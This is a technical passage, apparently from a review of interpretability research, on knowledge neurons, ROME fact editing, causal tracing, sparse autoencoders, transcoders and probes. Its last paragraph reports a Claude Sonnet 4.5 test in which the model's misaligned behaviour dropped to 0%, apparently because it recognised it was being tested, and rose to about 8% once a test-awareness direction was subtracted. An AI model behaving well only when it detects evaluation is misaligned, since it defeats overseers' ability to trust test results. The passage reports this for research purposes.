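Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by changing the vectors that each fact's selected neurons add to the residual stream. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases but gave the new one in only 34.4%. The same change to random neurons never produced the new answer, so the selected neurons matter.

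### Do these neurons hold facts or word patterns?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the word "those" has to agree with "horses". The method found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun tested with "these" or "those". Zeroing that neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used them.

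Zeroing this apparent plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often with plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons carry patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

A neuron for "more than one" might instead respond to "scattered" because of the word's meaning, since there is usually more than one scattered thing. The same method also finds grammar neurons in the same layers as the fact neurons. This shows that the method picks up many kinds of regularity, so a neuron it selects doesn't necessarily store facts, though it doesn't prove that the fact neurons hold none.

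The stronger part of the critique is that the edits achieve little. Zeroing the number neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

### ROME changes a whole matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from the idea that a fact is tied to a pattern across all the neurons in a layer. To choose the layer, they used *causal tracing*, which takes three runs of the model:

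1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. It reads the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually ruins the answer.
3. The noise stays, but the researchers restore some internal values from the first run and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of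 the prompt.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes the matrix $W_{out}$ in one of these layers. The list of neuron activations at the subject's last token is the *key* $k_*$. The *value* $v_*$ is an output that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

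$$\hat W = W_{out} + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_{out}\,k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ comes from the keys $K$ of a sample of Wikipedia text and records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together.

The formula gives the change to the matrix, $D$, that gives the subject its new value while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. The new value requires $Dk_* = v_* - W_{out}k_*$, and the disturbance to minimise is $\lVert DK\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(DCD^\top)$. At the minimum, $DC$ has to be a column vector times $k_*^\top$. Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives the formula, and the condition on $Dk_*$ fixes $\Lambda$.

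The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and all its columns are multiples of $\Lambda$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer. ROME adds some multiple of $\Lambda$ to the output vectors of nearly all 6,400 neurons in a layer, whereas a knowledge-neuron edit changes about four output vectors.

A layer with three neurons shows what this does. Suppose a subject has the key $(2, 1, 0)$ and its output has to change by $(5, -5)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, then $\Lambda = (1, -1)$, and the neurons' output vectors change by $(2, -2)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The subject's output therefore changes by $2(2,-2) + (1,-1) = (5,-5)$. But the output for another subject, with the key $(1, 0, 2)$, unintentionally changes by $(2, -2)$, or 40% of the edit.

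Now suppose the first neuron is active on much more text, so its entry in $C$ is 4 instead of 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1, 0)$ and $\Lambda = (2.5, -2.5)$. The intended change is the same, but the accidental one falls to 25%. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ moves the edit away from neurons that many other subjects use.

Meng and colleagues tested editing methods on 7,500 false statements. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The last column covers similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, such as other buildings in Seattle.

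| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins when rephrased | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron edits did little better than no edit. Comparing them with ROME doesn't isolate the effect of editing a few neurons rather than a whole layer, because ROME also optimises its new value for the desired answer, while the knowledge-neuron method adds a fixed embedding.

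### Does knowing where a fact is help to edit it?

ROME and its successors use causal tracing to locate facts (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2024). Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits generalised best in about the same layers where tracing effects peaked, which seems to justify this approach. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match holds for individual facts.

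"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect in nine layers and used ROME to edit the fact in each one. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. If a fact's location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had placed that fact.

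Edits were not more successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect in the edited layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with other editing methods, where the layer explained less. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same set-up as tracing. Even then, it explained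 only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 add 3 points to the score of "Seattle" through the residual stream. If someone edits layer 6 so that it adds 5 points to "Paris", the answer changes, although layer 6 had no part in the original answer and the 3 points for "Seattle" are still there. Hase and colleagues find this a little surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

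On this view, a successful edit shows where someone can change a model's answer. It is poor evidence that the model carries the fact there, which is what tracing finds. The study compared whole layers, but the same caution surely applies to claims about neurons, which researchers often support with edits.

Niu and colleagues agree about causal tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They think methods like ROME fail because they edit only MLP weights, while the whole circuit, including attention, produces the answer. They also found that the clear division between MLP layers that retrieve information and attention that copies it often disappears for grammar and for many facts.

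Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a more practical reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that track only the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out the extraction parts. Changing these could block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where other routes could still use it.

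They tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, partly with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and looked for where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned either those MLP layers, parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts of the same total size, or the whole model.

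Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the questions became multiple-choice. They were also harder to undo, since models retrained on half of the original facts recovered the other half more slowly or not at all. Using causal tracing to choose which parts to edit often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

So the location of an edit may matter little for producing a new answer to a familiar prompt, but rather more for removing the old one. The lookup mechanism in these experiments consists of several whole MLP layers, so the result doesn't imply that editing a few neurons could do the same.

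### When the new fact doesn't carry over

A successful edit can be tested further by rewording the question or asking about something the new fact implies. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's recommendation for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The edited model recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain".

They also edited a model to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a prompt started with Ottawa, it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. It also continued to call Rome the capital of Italy, which is less of a failure because the edit hadn't changed Italy's capital. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits.

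ROME's formula helps explain both failures. The edit's effect depends on how closely the current activations resemble the key, which comes from the last token of one subject. "Tooth pain" produces different activations from "toothache", and a prompt that begins with "Ottawa" may never produce the key for "Canada" before the model has to answer.

Niu and colleagues used ROME to change "are" to "is" in "The authors near the taxi drivers are". The edit affected other sentences about authors but none about pilots. They count this as a failure, but ROME aims to change one subject and leave similar ones alone, so this is the intended behaviour. It also means that ROME isn't a way to edit a concept such as "plural", which has to apply to every noun.

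Implied facts are harder still to update. According to Niu and colleagues, Yao's group changed a model's output for the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, then asked which city he had studied in. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rephrasings.

### When the old fact survives elsewhere

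In the example with layers 6 and 16 to 20, the old answer was still in the model and could return whenever the edit had less effect. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found a similar effect in models that take both pictures and text. After an edit based on questions with a picture, the models often gave the new answer to such questions but gave the old one when the same question was asked in text alone.

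FiNE, one of the methods tested, edits selected neurons. In the model InstructBLIP, its edits worked on 86% of questions with a picture and 68% of text-only questions. The figures were 92% and 80% in Qwen-VL, and in LLaVA they differed by only about four points.

To explain the gap, Fu and colleagues ranked each neuron by how much it directly raised the answer's score. They compared the 50 highest-ranked neurons for text-only questions with the 50 highest for questions that identified the subject only by a picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets was 0.018 in InstructBLIP and about 0.3 in Qwen-VL, so the separation depends a good deal on the model.

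They concluded that the models keep separate routes to the same fact. Their method, DECODE, therefore edits both sets of neurons, one after the other. Like the knowledge-neuron method, it changes only the output vectors of selected neurons, but it learns each change by gradient descent. It raised success on text-only questions to 93–96% in the three models. The models and data are very different from those of 2021, but the result suggests that the early edits failed partly because of how researchers changed the neurons, not only because they changed so few.

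The intermediate results fit the idea of separate routes less well. In InstructBLIP, where the neurons for pictures and for text hardly overlap, DECODE's edit to the picture neurons alone already produced the new answer on 87% of text-only questions and 84% of questions with pictures. In LLaVA, the same partial edit worked on 64% of text-only questions and 89% of those with pictures. An edit can evidently change an answer through neurons that normally contribute little to it, much as Hase and colleagues found for layers. A small overlap is therefore a reason to test the other route, but it doesn't show that the edit will fail there.

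### When other concepts change too

In the earlier toy network with three features in two units, removing one feature's direction weakened the other two. Edits to real models have similar side effects. Dai and colleagues tried to erase all the information BERT stored about where people work by deleting the output vectors of 20 neurons. Perplexity rose by 141% on that relation and by 10% on other relations. When they tried to erase places of birth, it rose by 107% on that relation and by only 1% on others.

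An edit can also change what a model says about subjects similar to the edited one. Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With two of the rival methods, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, but with ROME his field didn't change.

In newer experiments, editing selected neurons still changed a lot of unrelated output. Fu and colleagues compared each model's answers to unrelated questions before and after an edit, on a scale where 100 means no change. DECODE, which edits selected neurons, scored about 46 in InstructBLIP and 55 in LLaVA. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse, with scores from 1 to 32. SERAC scored above 96 everywhere because it stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the model unchanged. But on text-only questions, its edits worked less than 30% of the time, and the model mostly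 gave the old answer.

### One neuron or a cluster?

If features share neurons, changing fewer neurons should do less damage. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) compared small sets of individually chosen neurons with clusters of neurons in GPT-2 Large, using masculine and feminine words.

The researchers averaged the model's final activations over 2,000 biographical sentences for each gender and fed the result back in as if it were a token. They then zeroed each neuron in turn and measured how much the probabilities of words like "he" and "king" changed, compared with "she" and "queen". They labelled neurons "male" if they had a much larger effect on the masculine words, and "female" if they had a much larger effect on the feminine ones. To test these neurons, they gave the model short biographies and checked whether it gave more probability to masculine or feminine words as the next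 token.

| Neurons set to zero | Right for men | Right for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| Top cluster, setting "2" | 87.9% | 52.3% |
| Cluster, setting "100" | 16.8% | 9.7% |

A single neuron had a huge effect on one gender and almost none on the other, while removing clusters harmed both. But the clusters contained neurons with similar activations, which Shilov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to which neurons work together. The 11 male neurons, a group chosen by effect, worked very well. So the comparison favours selecting neurons by effect over selecting them by activity, and has less bearing on whether groups work better than single neurons for high-level concepts.

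It's also doubtful that the model lost the concept of a man. With 11 male neurons off, it chose feminine words for nearly everyone. Turning off neurons that raise the scores of all masculine words would produce this pattern, even if the model's earlier layers still distinguished men from women just as well. Kavuri and colleagues set the neurons' activations to zero. Replacing those activations with an average instead would help show whether the neurons carry information about the person or only add a constant push towards masculine words.

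The low accuracy in the last row of the table doesn't mean that the concept is gone. Each biography has only two possible outcomes, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that is wrong for 83% of men and 90% of women must still be distinguishing them and giving the opposite answer, unless the test differed from its description.

### Editing part of a neuron's range

Another way to limit the damage is to intervene on a neuron only some of the time. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a neuron shared by several concepts may take different typical values for each. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons, so the architecture gives us less reason to expect concepts to line up with them.

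For each concept, they measured a neuron's average activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over labelled examples. They then assigned the concept the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma],$$

which contains almost 99% of a normal distribution. To erase the concept, they set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell in this range. If a neuron averages 2 on joyful texts with a standard deviation of 0.4, they zero it between 1 and 3. A text about anger that gives it an activation of 4 is unaffected, but one that gives it 2.5 is not.

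They tried this on texts labelled by emotion, in the second-to-last layer of each model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the emotion they tried to erase and for the other emotions.

| Model | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Others, whole neuron | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| GPT-2 | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
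| Llama 3.2 3B | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |

In GPT-2, editing ranges instead of whole neurons erased the target emotion just as well and did less than half the damage to other emotions. General language ability also declined less. In Llama, zeroing whole neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 11.6, while using ranges raised it to 8.1. On film reviews, where the only labels are positive and negative, both methods lowered accuracy on the target label only moderately.

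Haider and colleagues made large edits, changing 50% of the layer's coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. Even with ranges, Llama lost 59 points on the emotions it was supposed to keep. A range that spans five standard deviations will often include typical values for other concepts, unless the concepts' averages are far apart. They report limited overlap for the most important neurons but much more for less important ones, and an edit of this size affects many of the less important ones.

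The ranges also depend on the labels. An activation between 1 and 3 may be a good sign of joy when every text expresses one of six emotions, but a recipe or a legal notice could produce the same value for an unrelated reason. The rise in perplexity on Wikipedia suggests this happens. Someone who wanted to leave such an edit switched on would need to test the ranges on ordinary text as well as on the other emotions.

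## Do learned features locate a concept better than neurons do?

Haider and colleagues tried to separate concepts that share a coordinate by dividing up the coordinate's range of values. Researchers more often replace the coordinates. If a concept is a direction across many neurons, they can train a second network to find such directions, then look for the concept among them instead of among the neurons.

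### Learning a dictionary of directions

The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned *dictionary*. Write $h$ for the list of neuron activations in an MLP layer. In the design used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, feature $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\bigr),$$

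and the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$ is

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

The *encoder* vector $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and the *decoder* vector $d_i$, which has length 1, is the feature's direction. Training adjusts these vectors and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

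The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than neurons can describe the same activations in many ways. In the earlier toy network, three features had directions 120° apart in two hidden units, so equal amounts of all three cancelled out. When only feature 2 is active, an autoencoder with the right directions could describe the hidden units as 1 of feature 2, or as 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 of features 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the same point. The first description has a penalty of $\lambda$ and the second has a penalty of $2.5\lambda$, so training favours the first.

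The penalty also makes the readings too low. If the true activation is 1, the loss for a reading $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.9 when $\lambda = 0.2$. Newer designs reduce this problem. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

A *transcoder* has almost the same equations but a different job. It takes the residual stream $x$ that enters the MLP layer and tries to predict what the layer will output:

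$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \text{loss} = \Bigl\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

An autoencoder trained on neurons describes the layer's state, but explaining what caused that state still requires explaining the neurons. A transcoder can replace the whole layer. Its features read from the residual stream and write to it, so researchers can calculate virtual weights between features in different layers, just as they can between neurons.

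### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-block transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They then trained autoencoders on the neurons' activations for 8 billion tokens. The autoencoders had dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features.

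One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

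The same was true of features for Hebrew and for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their correlations with the closest neurons were only 0.1 and 0.18.

The model also seems to use these directions. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and holding a feature at a high value made the model write text matching that feature. The autoencoder never receives the model's output during training, so it couldn't have learned these effects from the training data alone. Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. They could interpret only its single-token features.

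The researchers picked these examples because they were easy to test. To judge more typical units, one researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of each unit's activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale that, according to Cammarata, goes up to 14. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

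This is strong evidence that learned features can be much clearer than the neurons of the same layer. It is less certain how far this extends to other models, because a layer with only 512 neurons can give few concepts a neuron of their own. But neurons in larger models of the time were also hard to interpret. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews OpenAI's 2023 attempt to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically, in which only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions predicted their neuron's activations well. Cammarata, who started that project, now attributes much of the difference between that result and the recent 90% estimate to better tools and newer models.

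### One concept, several features

A dictionary can give one concept several features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. They call this *feature splitting*.

Of the three base64 features, one is mostly active on letters and another on digits. This distinction helps prediction because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers hadn't thought to look for. In one larger dictionary, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

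Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises a large one in less detail. If so, dictionary size matters less for understanding a model in outline. It still matters a lot for deleting a concept, because the number of features to remove depends on the size the researcher chose. Removing only the letters feature, for example, would leave the other base64 features in place.

Chanin and colleagues named a related problem *absorption*. A general feature doesn't activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose that "plural" and "keys" have directions $p$ and $q$ at right angles, and that the activations for the word "keys" are $p + q$. Separate features for the two directions would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature along $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ would reconstruct the same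 activations with a total of about 1.4. Training can therefore produce a "plural" feature that is active on "cars" and "houses" but not on "keys".

Such a feature would look convincing, since nearly every text that activated it would contain a plural. But someone who removed it to stop the model using plurals would find that the model could still use "keys". The Arabic feature seems to have similar gaps. It was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

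### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part may contain the concept someone is looking for. Bricken and colleagues replaced the model's neuron activations with the reconstruction and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting all the neurons to zero. By this measure, a dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution, and a dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5%.

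These percentages can overstate how well an autoencoder works. If a model has a loss of 2, and zeroing a layer raises it to 7, an autoencoder that raises it to 2.5 has recovered 90% of the loss. But an increase of 0.5 is very large for a language model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The exact figure depends on extrapolating how loss falls with compute, which is hard to do well. Tracing a circuit also takes dictionaries at many layers, which could increase the total error.

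### Many learned features are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see how much the transcoders add to the models' existing neurons.

To compare a transcoder feature with a neuron, they needed a single input direction for each neuron. In these models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$. When the first reading is large and positive, the activation is roughly their product, and its gradient is

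$$(u \cdot x)\,g + (g \cdot x)\,u.$$

If the two readings are about equal, this points along $g + u$. If the second is equally large but negative, it points along $u - g$. The neuron therefore has one input direction for strong positive activations and another for strong negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a learned feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder is close to one of these directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output vector. They usually counted vectors as close if their cosine was above 0.6 or 0.7, which is very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

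The table gives the results for Gemma 3, about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of feature activations they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Only a minority of the features match neurons, but those features are active more than ten times as often as the rest. The first column rises partly because the largest model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, while all four dictionaries have 262,000 features. In the first layers of Gemma 3 4B, almost no activations come from features that match neurons.

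Some well-known results from learned features also involve neurons. Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the length of the current line of text, which helps the model decide when to start a new one. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind, seven of which followed the activations of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

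A neuron feature is typically active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron, so it isn't always a copy of it. This may make the feature easier to interpret, because neurons are harder to explain when they are weakly active.

### Does a second run find the same features?

If a dictionary finds features that the model uses, training the dictionary again should find the same features. Bricken and colleagues got an encouraging result when they compared two separately trained transformers, each with its own autoencoder. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

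Shabalin and Piotrowski used a stricter test. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and its decoder had a close match in the other run. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 were shared. That is about the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately (20,480, from 10,240 neurons).

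But in the largest dictionary, 11,500 of the 22,000 shared features didn't match a neuron, up from 2,200 in the smallest. Larger dictionaries seem to find some reliable structure beyond neurons, though at a very low rate. The test covered only one layer of one model. Two features can also respond to the same text even when their weights are rather different, so they would pass the 2023 test and fail this one.

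Some of the features that didn't match neurons had hardly changed in training. In TopK transcoders, their encoders had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with almost zero for neuron features. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values, so the problem may be specific to TopK training.

In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder near a neuron's input direction instead of a random direction. After training, 92% of encoders had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The new dictionary reached the same loss faster. Very different sets of directions can evidently reconstruct a layer equally well, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

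### The right output for the wrong reason

A transcoder can also predict a layer's output well but respond differently from the layer when a researcher changes the inputs. Suppose the layer's output equals an input $a$, and another input $b$ nearly always equals $a$ in ordinary text. A transcoder that copies $b$ makes almost no errors on that text. But if a researcher changes $a$ and leaves $b$ alone, the layer's output changes and the transcoder's doesn't.

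The *Jacobian* is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For a transcoder, it is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over the active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between this table and the layer's own Jacobian. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B they studied most closely, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. Keeping the same number of the most active neurons instead gave a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher in the late layers of six transcoders.

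The test favours neurons, because a layer's Jacobian is by construction a sum with one term per neuron, and no transcoder with so few active features could score 1. But a score of 0.05 should still worry anyone who uses features outside the neuron-like group to predict the effect of an intervention.

Transcoders reproduce the layer's output more accurately than the most active neurons alone, which leave much more of its variance unexplained. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected those neurons' output with one trained matrix per layer, the model's final predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to preserve the predictions, which gives neurons an advantage unless the transcoders were trained similarly.

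### The case for each unit

Neurons also outperformed learned features on the 113 broader detection tasks mentioned earlier, in all nine pairings of a model with a dictionary. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.877, against 0.849 for the best transcoder feature. With 16 units each, the scores were 0.919 and 0.907. In 2025, Ye and colleagues had already treated neurons as a ready-made dictionary by ignoring their weaker activations. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, this can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks, though Ye and colleagues describe such units in their paper's title only as "nearly as interpretable".

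Cammarata adds a more basic objection to learned features. A dictionary is a second model, so someone who studies it may learn about the dictionary instead of the original network. A neuron is certainly part of the network's computation, even if it's hard to describe.

The case for learned features is strongest when a concept has no neuron of its own. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to other things. Transcoder features each combine two to four neurons, and some respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined one of the three neurons and found that its activations related to red formed a clear cluster, separate from its other uses. This is close to what the theory of superposition predicts.

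More broadly, transcoders often have features for word pairs, while ordinary models' neurons almost never do. Learned features also score higher than neurons when language models write and test descriptions of individual units. Neurons may therefore be good enough for strong activations in late layers but a poor guide to fine distinctions, early layers and weak activations.

### A simple probe is hard to beat

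A researcher who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples can instead train a supervised probe to learn a direction for that concept from the activations, without a dictionary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with autoencoder probes on the same 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and basketball players. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary probes ranged from logistic regression to neural networks and used the residual stream directly at the last token. The autoencoder probes used up to 128 features, selecting those whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

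Trying many methods and reporting only the best can make a new method look useful by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task on one set of examples and tested it on another. They did this first with only ordinary probes to choose from, then with autoencoder probes as well. In standard conditions, adding the autoencoder probes made the average result slightly worse. The researchers had expected features to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a dictionary already contains likely concepts, but the features did not help on average in any of these conditions.

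A feature's label can be misleading. A feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature responded to an English expression rather than to the concept of a living room. An ordinary probe trained on English did better on the translated texts.

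Comparisons with weak baselines had also made autoencoders look better than they were. Autoencoder probes that could use features from every token beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the ordinary probes used only the last token. This share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to.

The features did reveal things that nobody was looking for. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the best features for telling the two apart responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature marked sentences as ungrammatical that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical, and many of those labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues first reached these conclusions using the features, and later reached them with ordinary probes too.

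They don't judge autoencoders in general by these results. Even a perfect list of a model's features might improve classification only slightly, because ordinary probes already classify well. Probes are also an imperfect way to *locate* a concept, because a probe may assemble the concept from other information. Olah gives the example of a classifier that detects "red" in a network with no red feature.

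### Which unit for which job

The evidence favours a supervised probe for detecting a known concept, provided there are labelled examples and some of them resemble the cases where the probe will be used. A dictionary is more useful for finding out which concepts can be detected. Checking single neurons is a reasonable first step because it requires no training.

For tracing a computation, neurons now look like a good default in late layers. They are exact parts of the model, and Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of learned features. In nearly every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, at least 40% of the late-layer features in traced circuits were neuron features, so the two methods often find the same units. Transcoders are more useful in early layers. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also accounted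 for more of the traced influence than neurons did, but TopK transcoders didn't.

A unit that detects a concept well may not be useful for steering, which needs a direction that changes the output in the intended way. A 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Learned features have had mixed results in changing what models do. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which switching features off was the best way to stop a model writing a certain kind of code, and another in which features were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

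Researchers can steer a model using directions found without a dictionary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, which they could do without knowing which neurons made up that direction.

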